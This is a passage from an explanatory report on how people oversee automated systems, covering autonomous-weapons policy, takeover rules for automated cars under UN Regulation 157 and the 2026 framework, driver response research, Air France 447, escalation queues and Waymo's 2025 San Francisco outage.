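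The exempt weapons may select only materiel targets, such as missiles and drones, and not people. The operator must be able to intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. The exemptions remove only the senior review, so the ordinary tests and legal reviews still apply. The senior officials may still approve a weapon that does not qualify for an exemption, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive their review in cases of urgent military need.

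The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. Within those limits, the weapon may continue without further input from the operator. If it cannot complete the attack within them, it must end the attack or obtain further input before continuing.

These provisions date from January 2023, and the policy has been changing. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 apparently removed the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The memorandum emphasises the chain of command and calls for "controllable" AI. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system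 and take corrective action, which is closer to a veto than to approval.

The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a bill that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

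### What the US and China said

In November 2024 the US and China agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Their presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this. In December the columnist Catherine Thorbecke described the Chinese account, according to which the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

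Neither phrase determines what happens when a person does not respond. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defence in the morning is "involved" in what it shoots down that afternoon, and so is an officer who approves every shot. A useful agreement would have to specify which kind of involvement is enough for which targets.

### Authorising force in advance

Supporters of advance authorisation point out that it is already normal. An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" implies continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack. For example, the crew that launches a homing missile cannot approve each turn it makes. The article instead refers to human judgment, which people exercise when they authorise force before deploying a weapon. It adds that US forces in the Indo-Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications, and a weapon that had to wait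 for permission would then be useless.

Michael Santoro goes further in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He gives the example of a soldier who sees a white van after a report has linked one to a threat. The soldier can miss a real threat or attack an innocent driver, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro argues that commanders should settle this trade-off in advance, through doctrine and law, rather than leave it to a frightened person with seconds to decide. People at the scene would monitor the system for general breakdown instead of second-guessing individual attacks. Critics object that combat is too varied for any model, but Santoro replies that a stressed soldier is unlikely to do better in a situation too novel for the model.

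This is the strongest case for acting without a decision, and much of it is right. Rules people write calmly can be better than choices they make in panic. But the reply about novelty supports letting the machine act only if somebody has to attack. If neither the model nor the soldier can tell what is in the van, the better default is usually not to fire.

The trade-off also depends on how common the threat is, so designers cannot settle it by fixing error rates. Suppose the system recognises 95% of hostile vans and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If 1 van in 20 is hostile, half of the vans it flags are hostile. If 1 in 1,000 is hostile, only about 2% are, and the other 98% carry innocent people. Authorising the system to act would be indefensible in the second case, even with identical settings, so somebody has to know how common the threat is in that place on that day.

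The US Patriot air-defence system showed the problem in 2003, when it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust it. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

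Opponents also doubt that the rules are specific enough. Human Rights Watch criticises the 2023 directive for leaving "appropriate" undefined, and notes that the directive's own list of possible failures includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A person who authorises an attack hours in advance cannot know which of these will occur. The same error can also repeat across every copy of a weapon before anybody notices, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another.

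Requiring approval for each attack would not remove the danger. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reports that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected targets in Gaza and made errors up to 10% of the time. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. Aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the error. In both cases, people were in the loop but had little independent information or did not use it.

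Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. The June memorandum then told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. This is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a ship's defences will work, but it means that the military and the legislature, rather than the AI's supplier, have to set the limits on a weapon.

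Advance authorisation is therefore easiest to defend when it is narrow. A captain who activates a missile defence system over open sea for the next hour knows roughly what it will meet and can switch it off if an airliner approaches. Waiting for approval of each shot could let a missile sink the ship. Permission to attack any white van in a city for a month has none of these advantages. The targets are people, the share of hostile vans changes from street to street, and waiting often does little harm, so the weapon should not fire if the operator has not responded.

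## Takeover: moving control from the AI to a person

An operator who responds may want to run the process herself instead of only approving or vetoing one decision, or the AI may ask her to take over. A takeover gives her the whole task while it is in progress, whereas an override can leave the AI working on everything except the disputed decision. If the control room operator vetoes the blackout, the AI can keep forecasting loads and preparing other remedies. A takeover would immediately leave her to do all of that herself, including the parts the AI was doing well.

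This makes takeover a burdensome way to disagree, so a company should let its operators stop a single action without taking over. A partial takeover is often better. The operator could do the switching herself and leave voltage control to the AI, as long as the display shows who has which task.

### From the request to stable control

The word "takeover" suggests a single moment, but a driver who receives a takeover request has to get through several steps.

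| Step | In the car | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The car sounds an alarm and shows a signal | The alarm comes too late, or resembles another one |
| Attention | The driver looks up from a film | The driver is asleep, or wants to finish the scene |
| Understanding | The driver sees that the lane is ending and a lorry is alongside | The driver looks at the road but misses the hazard |
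| Physical control | The driver grips the wheel and reaches the pedals | The seat is too far back, or a laptop is in the way |
| Confirmation | The car detects that the driver is in control and shows it | The driver believes the car is still steering |
| Stabilisation | The driver holds a steady course at a suitable speed | The driver steers too sharply and overcorrects |

People do not always complete these steps in order. A startled driver can grip the wheel within two seconds, long before understanding why the alarm sounded. A system that treats hands on the wheel as proof of readiness may transfer control too early.

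Even a driver who is watching the road may not understand the need to act. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in 2018 with 76 people, who supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved aside and revealed a stationary object, which the car did not avoid. Although the participants had been told to intervene when necessary, 21 of them (28%) hit the object, most with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They had apparently come to expect the car to handle the situation. The experiment involved no takeover request, so an alarm might have helped, but it shows that where drivers look and whether they hold the wheel are imperfect signs of whether they understand the need to act.

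To confirm a transfer of control, one pilot says "I have control" and the other answers "You have control", so that both know who is flying. A transfer between a machine and a person needs an equivalent, because it is dangerous if both steer at once or if neither does.

### UN Regulation 157

The most detailed rules on takeover are for cars that keep their lane by themselves. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drivers activate on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is active, it does all the driving, and the driver may do something else but must stay available. The speed limit for these systems was originally 60 km/h and has been 130 km/h since January 2023, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

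The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and the timing of the request depends on the cause. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or for a system failure, the request must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

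After asking the driver to take over, the car keeps driving. It may slow down but normally must not stop. Any film on the car's own screen must switch off. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the request unless the car has a severe failure.

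In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate. The car therefore has to request a takeover at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, before a planned event.

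The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

### Checking that the driver is available

A takeover request is useless if nobody can respond to it, so Regulation 157 also requires the car to monitor the driver. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must request a takeover. It must also find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover.

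These limits add up if, for example, a driver faints at 130 km/h just after showing both signs and the car uses all the time it is allowed.

| Seconds after fainting | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 | Treats the driver as unavailable and gives a warning |
| 45 | Requests a takeover |
| 49 | Strengthens the request |
| 55 | May begin the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 64 | Comes to a stop |

The car could travel about two kilometres before it started slowing down. This is acceptable only because the system is still driving competently during that time. A camera that detects closed eyes could start the sequence much sooner, and the rules allow the car to treat a driver as unavailable at any moment.

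### Override and takeover in the same car

Regulation 157 defines a system override as a driver's input that has priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system remains active. Whether an override becomes a takeover depends mainly on whether the driver is holding the wheel.

| What the driver does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Steers firmly enough while holding the wheel | The system switches off, and the driver has taken over |
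| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | The same |
| Brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel | The car brakes harder, the system stays on, and it requests a takeover |
| Uses the direction indicator | The system requests a takeover |
| Presses the off switch while in control of the steering | The driver has taken over |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a request, while looking at the road or mirrors | The driver has taken over |

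The accelerator gives the driver less power to override the system than the brake does. Pressing it may override the system's speed control, but only if the system can still meet the regulation's other requirements. All these inputs must exceed a threshold, so that a driver who brushes against the wheel does not take over by accident.

The distinction between braking with and without a grip on the wheel is sensible. A driver who brakes hard without holding the wheel clearly wants to slow down but isn't ready to steer. The car can slow down as the driver wants and keep handling the rest of the driving until the driver is ready.

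After a takeover, the car must not switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed, because the driver might then be unsure how much the car is still doing. It is allowed to reduce its steering support gradually, and its emergency braking system stays on.

### When the car may reject the driver's input

The introduction to Regulation 157 says that the driver can override the system "at any time", but paragraph 6.3.6 lets the system reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input if it detects that the input has created an imminent risk of collision. A risk is "imminent" if the car could no longer avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s².

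In this case, the car may block its driver's input. The exception covers any control, including the brake, but does not require carmakers to use it, so they can choose soft protection, hard protection or neither. A suppressed steering input does not switch the system off, so the driver does not take over.

The exception helps a driver who is startled awake and steers towards a lorry. But the regulation does not require the system to compare the collision risk with the danger of staying in the lane, so the system could stop a driver from steering away from an obstacle, as in Inagaki's example of the braking tanker.

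In an emergency manoeuvre, the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² or swerves because a collision is imminent. There is no time for a takeover, so the car acts without requesting one. The system continues driving afterwards. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, the car may delay this until the danger has passed.

In May 2026 Britain proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. That would remove the conflict with paragraph 6.3.6, but the promise would still be inexact because the car may also delay deactivation.

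### What the 2026 regulation changes

Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems on motorway-like roads. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a framework for automated driving in general. The framework consists of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation (No. 185) and a Global Technical Regulation, and relies more on each manufacturer's safety case than on fixed tests.

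The framework distinguishes automated features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from those that work without one. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AutoCrypt, explains that a feature that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the framework's term for a fallback state.

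The fallback user must be inside the vehicle. According to the online glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, that person must be correctly seated, able to take over and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. The framework therefore does not recognise a remote fallback user who takes over by data link. A company that runs empty taxis needs features of the second type, which must reach safety without human help. The fallback user must also look towards the area relevant to driving, a requirement that was the subject of a late amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

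These checks fit the steps of takeover better than a timer alone, since ten seconds can pass without the driver understanding the situation. But the framework has gaps. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They note that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They want warnings to grow stronger if the user does not re-engage, and the vehicle to suspend films and similar activities when the handover starts. Regulation 157 already contains versions of both rules.

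Other proposals go further than Regulation 157. The system would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could increase it again if the vehicle responded unsafely. If the user was not properly engaged when time ran out, the system would have to end the handover and enter the mitigated risk condition. If there was too little time for a handover, it would have to enter that condition directly. The user would also have to respond appropriately to the transfer, which is better evidence of understanding than touching the wheel.

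Letting the system take control back is harder to judge. It would protect a driver who overcorrects after a sudden handover. But it would also let the system steer against the driver during a takeover, when the driver is least sure who is in control, so the vehicle would need to make the change of control unmistakable.

### Legal status of the 2026 regulation

After the June vote, Regulation 185 still had to go through the adoption procedure of a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members in a notification dated 30 July 2026. They will be considered to have adopted it unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. If adopted, the regulation enters into force on the date of adoption, but it does not then bind members that object or give notice that they do not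 intend to apply it from that date.

In early December 2026 Regulation 185 is therefore still a draft. The six-month period in the notification determines when it enters into force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that this was expected in about a month. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a different treaty, from 1998, and has no direct legal effect until a country writes it into national law.

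A working group on further changes holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists the group's deadline for draft proposals as January 2029, so the October proposals could take years to become law.

### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers usually measure takeover in a driving simulator. The participant lets the car drive, often while reading or playing a game, until an alarm sounds. Takeover time runs from the alarm to the first deliberate steering or braking, or in some studies to when the driver switches off the automation.

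A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded later if they were holding a phone or tablet, if they were doing something that needed their eyes, or if the request was only visual. They responded sooner if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

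Drivers also responded sooner when the situation was more urgent, which makes these averages harder to interpret. A study in which the alarm sounds five seconds before a collision will find short takeover times because drivers have no choice, but this doesn't show that five seconds is enough. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the slowest drivers fall furthest behind in the situations that are already slow.

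Drivers take much longer to resume control when they are not under pressure. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed with no hazard ahead. The median response time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

If takeover times in ordinary traffic had a median of 6.1 seconds and the same spread as response times in the invented control room, about 16% of drivers would need more than ten seconds. The ten seconds allowed by Regulation 157 are thus reasonable for most drivers, but the rest depend on the minimum risk manoeuvre. The stronger warning after four seconds, which Eriksson and Stanton did not test, would make some of the slow drivers respond faster.

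### How well they drive afterwards

A fast takeover is not always a safe one, so judging drivers by takeover time alone can put a worse response ahead of a better one. Suppose a car at 120 km/h is 333 metres, or ten seconds, from a stationary lorry when the alarm sounds. One driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane without checking the mirror. Another looks around first and brakes after six seconds. The second driver still has 133 metres left and, braking at 6 m/s², needs 93 metres to stop.

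Researchers therefore also record what happens after the takeover, including how close the car came to a collision, how sharply the driver steered, whether the driver checked the mirrors, and how much the car wandered in its lane. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers who got five seconds' warning reacted faster than those who got seven, but drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking more. The drivers with seven seconds spent most of the extra time looking and deciding, which researchers would count as delay if they measured only reaction time.

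Drivers take longer to steady their steering than to take over. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that they could need 35 to 40 seconds after automation switched off. The drivers were in control for most of that time, so a regulator who looked only at takeover times would have counted them as ready. To judge whether its warning is long enough, a carmaker should measure both the takeover time and the time drivers need to steady their steering. It should count a shorter takeover time as an improvement only if the driving afterwards is at least as good.

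These experiments probably underestimate the problem in some ways, because participants expect an alarm, as operators do in a rehearsal, and few have used the system daily for a year. They probably overstate it in others, because a simulator poses no physical danger, which may make people slower to put down their book.

### Air France flight 447

Reacting quickly to a sudden handover can be of little use, as one airline flight showed. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needed a reliable airspeed reading, so it disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. The flight control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

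| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 02:10:06 | The co-pilot in the right seat announces that he has the controls |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

All 228 people on board died. The co-pilot had taken physical control within about a second, which is an excellent takeover by the measure most simulator studies use. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Holding the nose and the thrust near their normal settings would have kept the aircraft safe until valid airspeed readings returned, which happened within about a minute of the disconnection.

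According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the crew of Air France Flight 447 never understood that the plane had stalled. The instruments made the stall harder to recognize. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, could then bring the warning back and make the action seem like a mistake.

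The pilots also did not confirm who had control. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the other co-pilot announced that he was taking control and pressed the button that gives his sidestick priority. The first co-pilot took priority back almost at once without saying so. The two sidesticks do not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same type of aircraft and kept control, so the task was feasible. But automation had handled cruise flight for the two co-pilots until it no longer could, and the BEA found that neither had been trained in manual flying at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

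In the terms of Regulation 157, the pilots received a transition demand with no transition phase. An autopilot that held the last attitude and thrust for a minute, while alerting the crew that the airspeed readings had failed, would have given them time to understand the problem before they had to act. This fallback is not always safe, since an aircraft may be climbing or turning when the readings fail, but in level cruise it seems clearly better than disconnecting at once.

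### Loss of skill

A person who takes over also needs to be able to do the task. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that skills decline without use. Later evidence supports her, though some skills decline more than others.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator in 2014. They reduced the automation step by step to see which skills the pilots had kept. The pilots were somewhat rusty at scanning the instruments and handling the controls, but mostly adequate. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. The crew of Flight 447 needed the last two skills. Pilots who said they kept their minds on the flight while the automation was on tended to retain more of their skills.

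Manual flying skill also suffers when pilots rarely practise it. In a 2016 study, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did, so a pilot with thousands of hours may be less fit to take over than a less experienced colleague who flew by hand last week.

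There is now some evidence of the same effect with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use an AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study compared 1,443 patients across the two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The drop is still concerning because it appeared within months and among experienced specialists.

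The obvious remedy for fading skills is practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. A grid company could have its operators resolve minor overloads themselves on quiet days, with the AI checking their work. This is somewhat less efficient, and the operators will occasionally choose a worse solution than the AI would. But if the AI always does the work, operators gradually lose the skill the company relies on them to have when they take over.

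### Whether takeover on request can be safe

Some engineers think automation that relies on takeover is wrong in principle. Google reached this view after letting employees use an experimental motorway system around 2013. Cameras in the cars showed drivers using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, who later led its successor company Waymo, said the drivers had lost awareness of the situation and found it hard to take over. The company dropped the feature and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

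One argument is that people watch automation less, and practise the task less themselves, as the automation improves. The system then requests a takeover only in situations it cannot handle, which are likely to be hard for people too. Improving the system makes these requests rarer, but it may make each takeover worse.

Supporters of takeover reply that nobody has to rely on the driver alone. A long warning lets most people re-engage, and the fallback state protects those who do not. A simple formula shows when this reply works. Let q be the share of drivers who do not take over in time, f the chance that going to the fallback state causes a serious accident, and e the chance that a driver who takes over in time causes one. The risk per request is

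qf + (1 − q)e

If the car went straight to its fallback state without requesting a takeover, the risk would be f. Requesting a takeover is safer exactly when e is less than f, that is, when a driver who has just taken over is safer than the automatic stop. The share of late drivers affects how much the request reduces risk, but doesn't change which option is safer.

Suppose that 16% of drivers respond too late to a takeover request, so the car stops by itself, and that stopping on a motorway causes a serious accident once in 1,000 times. If drivers who take over in time have one such accident in 2,000 takeovers, requesting a takeover leads to 5.8 accidents per 10,000 requests, compared with 10 if the car always stops. If a rushed handover raises the drivers' rate to one in 500, the total rises to 18.4, and the car should stop without asking. This calculation assumes that late drivers don't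 make the stop more dangerous, for example by grabbing the wheel partway through.

This favours takeover for a motorway exit that the car can announce minutes ahead, because the driver has time to recover and stopping in the lane would be needlessly dangerous. It counts against takeover when a sensor fails five seconds before a bend. The October proposal to go directly to a mitigated risk condition when time is too short follows the same logic. The principled objection therefore holds for sudden handovers but goes too far when it extends to planned ones.

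The reply is weakest where there is no good fallback state, or where the fault that triggers the request also disables the fallback. A car that can no longer detect the road may also be unable to find the hard shoulder. In the case of the overloaded line, with 90 seconds left, the grid company should let its operator override the one decision she disputes and keep the AI on the remaining tasks. It should offer her full control of the grid only once the line has cooled.

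## Escalation: who may be asked and what happens meanwhile

An operator who keeps the task may still not want to make a particular decision alone. She can escalate it in several directions, usually while the process keeps running.

| Who escalates | To whom or what | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The operator | It asks whether it may cut off the district |
| The operator | A supervisor | She asks for permission to black out 40,000 homes |
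| The operator | A specialist | She asks an engineer why the AI chose this district |
| Anyone | A stop | A technician halts all switching because a colleague is still working on a line |

A stop removes the danger and leaves the decision for later. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower route, in which staff who correct an AI's outputs in real time can flag problems they cannot solve to its developers, who may then retrain it. Retraining comes too late for the current incident but may help in the next one.

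### Rights, duties and deadlines

A right to escalate lets the operator ask for help without being penalised. A duty to escalate requires her to ask, for example before cutting power to more than 10,000 homes. A right to act without asking lets her cut off a district and explain afterwards, much as a pilot can act first in an emergency. Company rules can easily blur these distinctions. "Consult the duty manager about major disconnections" could mean that she may phone the manager, must phone, or must wait for the manager's consent.

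Whether an operator may consult a manager or must get the manager's consent matters most when the manager doesn't answer. An operator who may consult can go ahead, but one who needs consent has to know how long to keep trying and what to do after that. Every escalation rule therefore needs a deadline and a default action, because otherwise an unanswered call has the same effect as a decision to do nothing.

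The deadline also has to leave time to act. Suppose the operator understands the overload at second 40 and phones her manager. She needs five seconds to give the command to cut off the district, and the cutoff takes another ten seconds to relieve the line, so she must stop waiting at second 75. That gives the manager 35 seconds to pick up the phone, understand the problem and decide. If managers have the same response times as the operators in the earlier example, with a median of 60 seconds, only 14% will answer in time.

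Toyota's assembly lines have a rule that works within such short times. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the work station, and stops there if the leader has not solved the problem. Everyone knows the deadline and the default. Stopping is also an easy default to choose, because it costs money but rarely hurts anyone.

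### One supervisor and a queue

A person who can answer one request quickly may still be unable to answer many. Suppose a remote supervisor takes requests from a fleet of machines and needs an average of 90 seconds for each. The supervisor can handle 40 requests an hour, but even at 39 an hour some would have to wait, because requests arrive at random and several can come close together.

If λ is the number of requests per hour and μ the number the supervisor can handle, the average wait in hours is

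W = (λ/μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

This is the standard formula for requests that arrive independently and are mostly quick to handle but occasionally slow. At 30 requests an hour, W is 0.75 ÷ 10 hours, or 4.5 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before handling starts | Requests fully answered within 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 39% |
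| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes | 22% |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 10% |
| 39 | 97.5% | about 58 minutes | 2% |

Going from 30 to 39 requests an hour raises the workload by 30% but makes the wait about thirteen times as long. The supervisor, who was busy three quarters of the time at the lower rate, is now almost always busy and has hardly any time to clear a backlog.

These waits are long-run averages, and at a steady 39 requests an hour they would take days to approach 58 minutes. The average waits would be half as long if every request took exactly 90 seconds. But a real emergency can push demand well past capacity. At 80 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 40 an hour, so a machine that sends a request after the first hour waits about an hour.

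At 39 requests an hour, adding a second supervisor cuts the average wait from 58 minutes to 28 seconds. With one supervisor, reducing the handling time from 90 seconds to 60 cuts the wait to under two minutes. The supervisor could also take urgent requests first. If 3 of the 39 are urgent, those wait 1.6 minutes on average and the others wait 63. This is worthwhile if the machines can identify urgent requests, but 1.6 minutes is still too long for a power line that will disconnect in 90 seconds.

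### The San Francisco power cut

The formula assumes that one machine's request does not make another's more likely. A city-wide power cut breaks that assumption, because every machine meets the same problem at once.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car could request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the state regulator. SFMTA gave the city's account, also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation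 Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Traffic signals go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble with them | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | City |
| About 17:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, and some cars wait at dark junctions for an answer | Waymo |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes | City |
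| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall of its cars | Waymo |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports to the city about driverless cars peak | City |

The accounts agree on the evening but not quite on the afternoon, since the car at the substation was in the way well before requests surged. It may have stopped for some other reason.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help. In more than 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, and in the rest staff or first responders had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates how often a car was waiting for confirmation.

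The cars waited by default, which is safe for one car at one dark junction but can block traffic across a city when a whole fleet does it. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. A company that expands its fleet therefore has to retest its defaults, even if the cars' software has not changed.

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Its emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted the company directly. According to a summary of a March 2026 hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars. The surge that left cars blocking roads therefore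 also made it harder for firefighters to report them. An emergency hotline needs separate staff who don't handle the fleet's routine requests.

Outsiders cannot work out how close Waymo's remote staff normally are to the maximum number of requests they can handle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, but the calculation also needs the number of requests and the time each takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none would disclose how often its vehicles receive human help.

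Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert for sudden rises in requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo also said at the hearing that it can increase remote staffing with demand. Removing unnecessary requests seems a better remedy than adding staff, who take time to arrive, but it works only for causes that someone has anticipated. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused service again in November 2026 after cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams.

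California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that autonomous vehicle companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A fast answer is useful only if the person who answers can get the car moved. The same rules let local emergency officials send electronic instructions that close an area to driverless vehicles, which may help more because the officials no longer have to ask anyone.

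### Who drives while remote staff advise

Waymo's remote staff answer specific questions from the car's software, which can use or reject their answers. The staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said the software resolves the vast majority of its questions itself before an answer arrives. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

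Tesla is an exception. Its remote staff can take over a car rather than just advise it, driving at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Markey's office. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but it had not used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey.

In most of these systems, the machine has final authority over the person advising it, which makes sense for avoiding collisions. The car detects a cyclist immediately, while the adviser sees the cyclist after a delay and may be answering a question about road conditions that have since changed. But advice can still determine what the car does, as an incident in Austin, Texas, shows.

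On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety board, reports that the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

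Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is more plausible when the car can check the advice against what it detects. For example, a car can reject a suggested path through a cyclist because it detects the cyclist. The car in this incident presumably requested help with the bus because it could not reliably interpret the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The agent therefore effectively controlled the decision, whatever the company calls the role.

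The car had already stopped, which was the right default, and the escalation led it to do something worse. Waiting for the bus to leave would have caused little delay. Waymo could require two people to agree before a car passes a bus that might be loading children. This would double the number of such requests, but school buses are rare enough that the extra requests should be manageable.

### Grid operators' authority to disconnect customers

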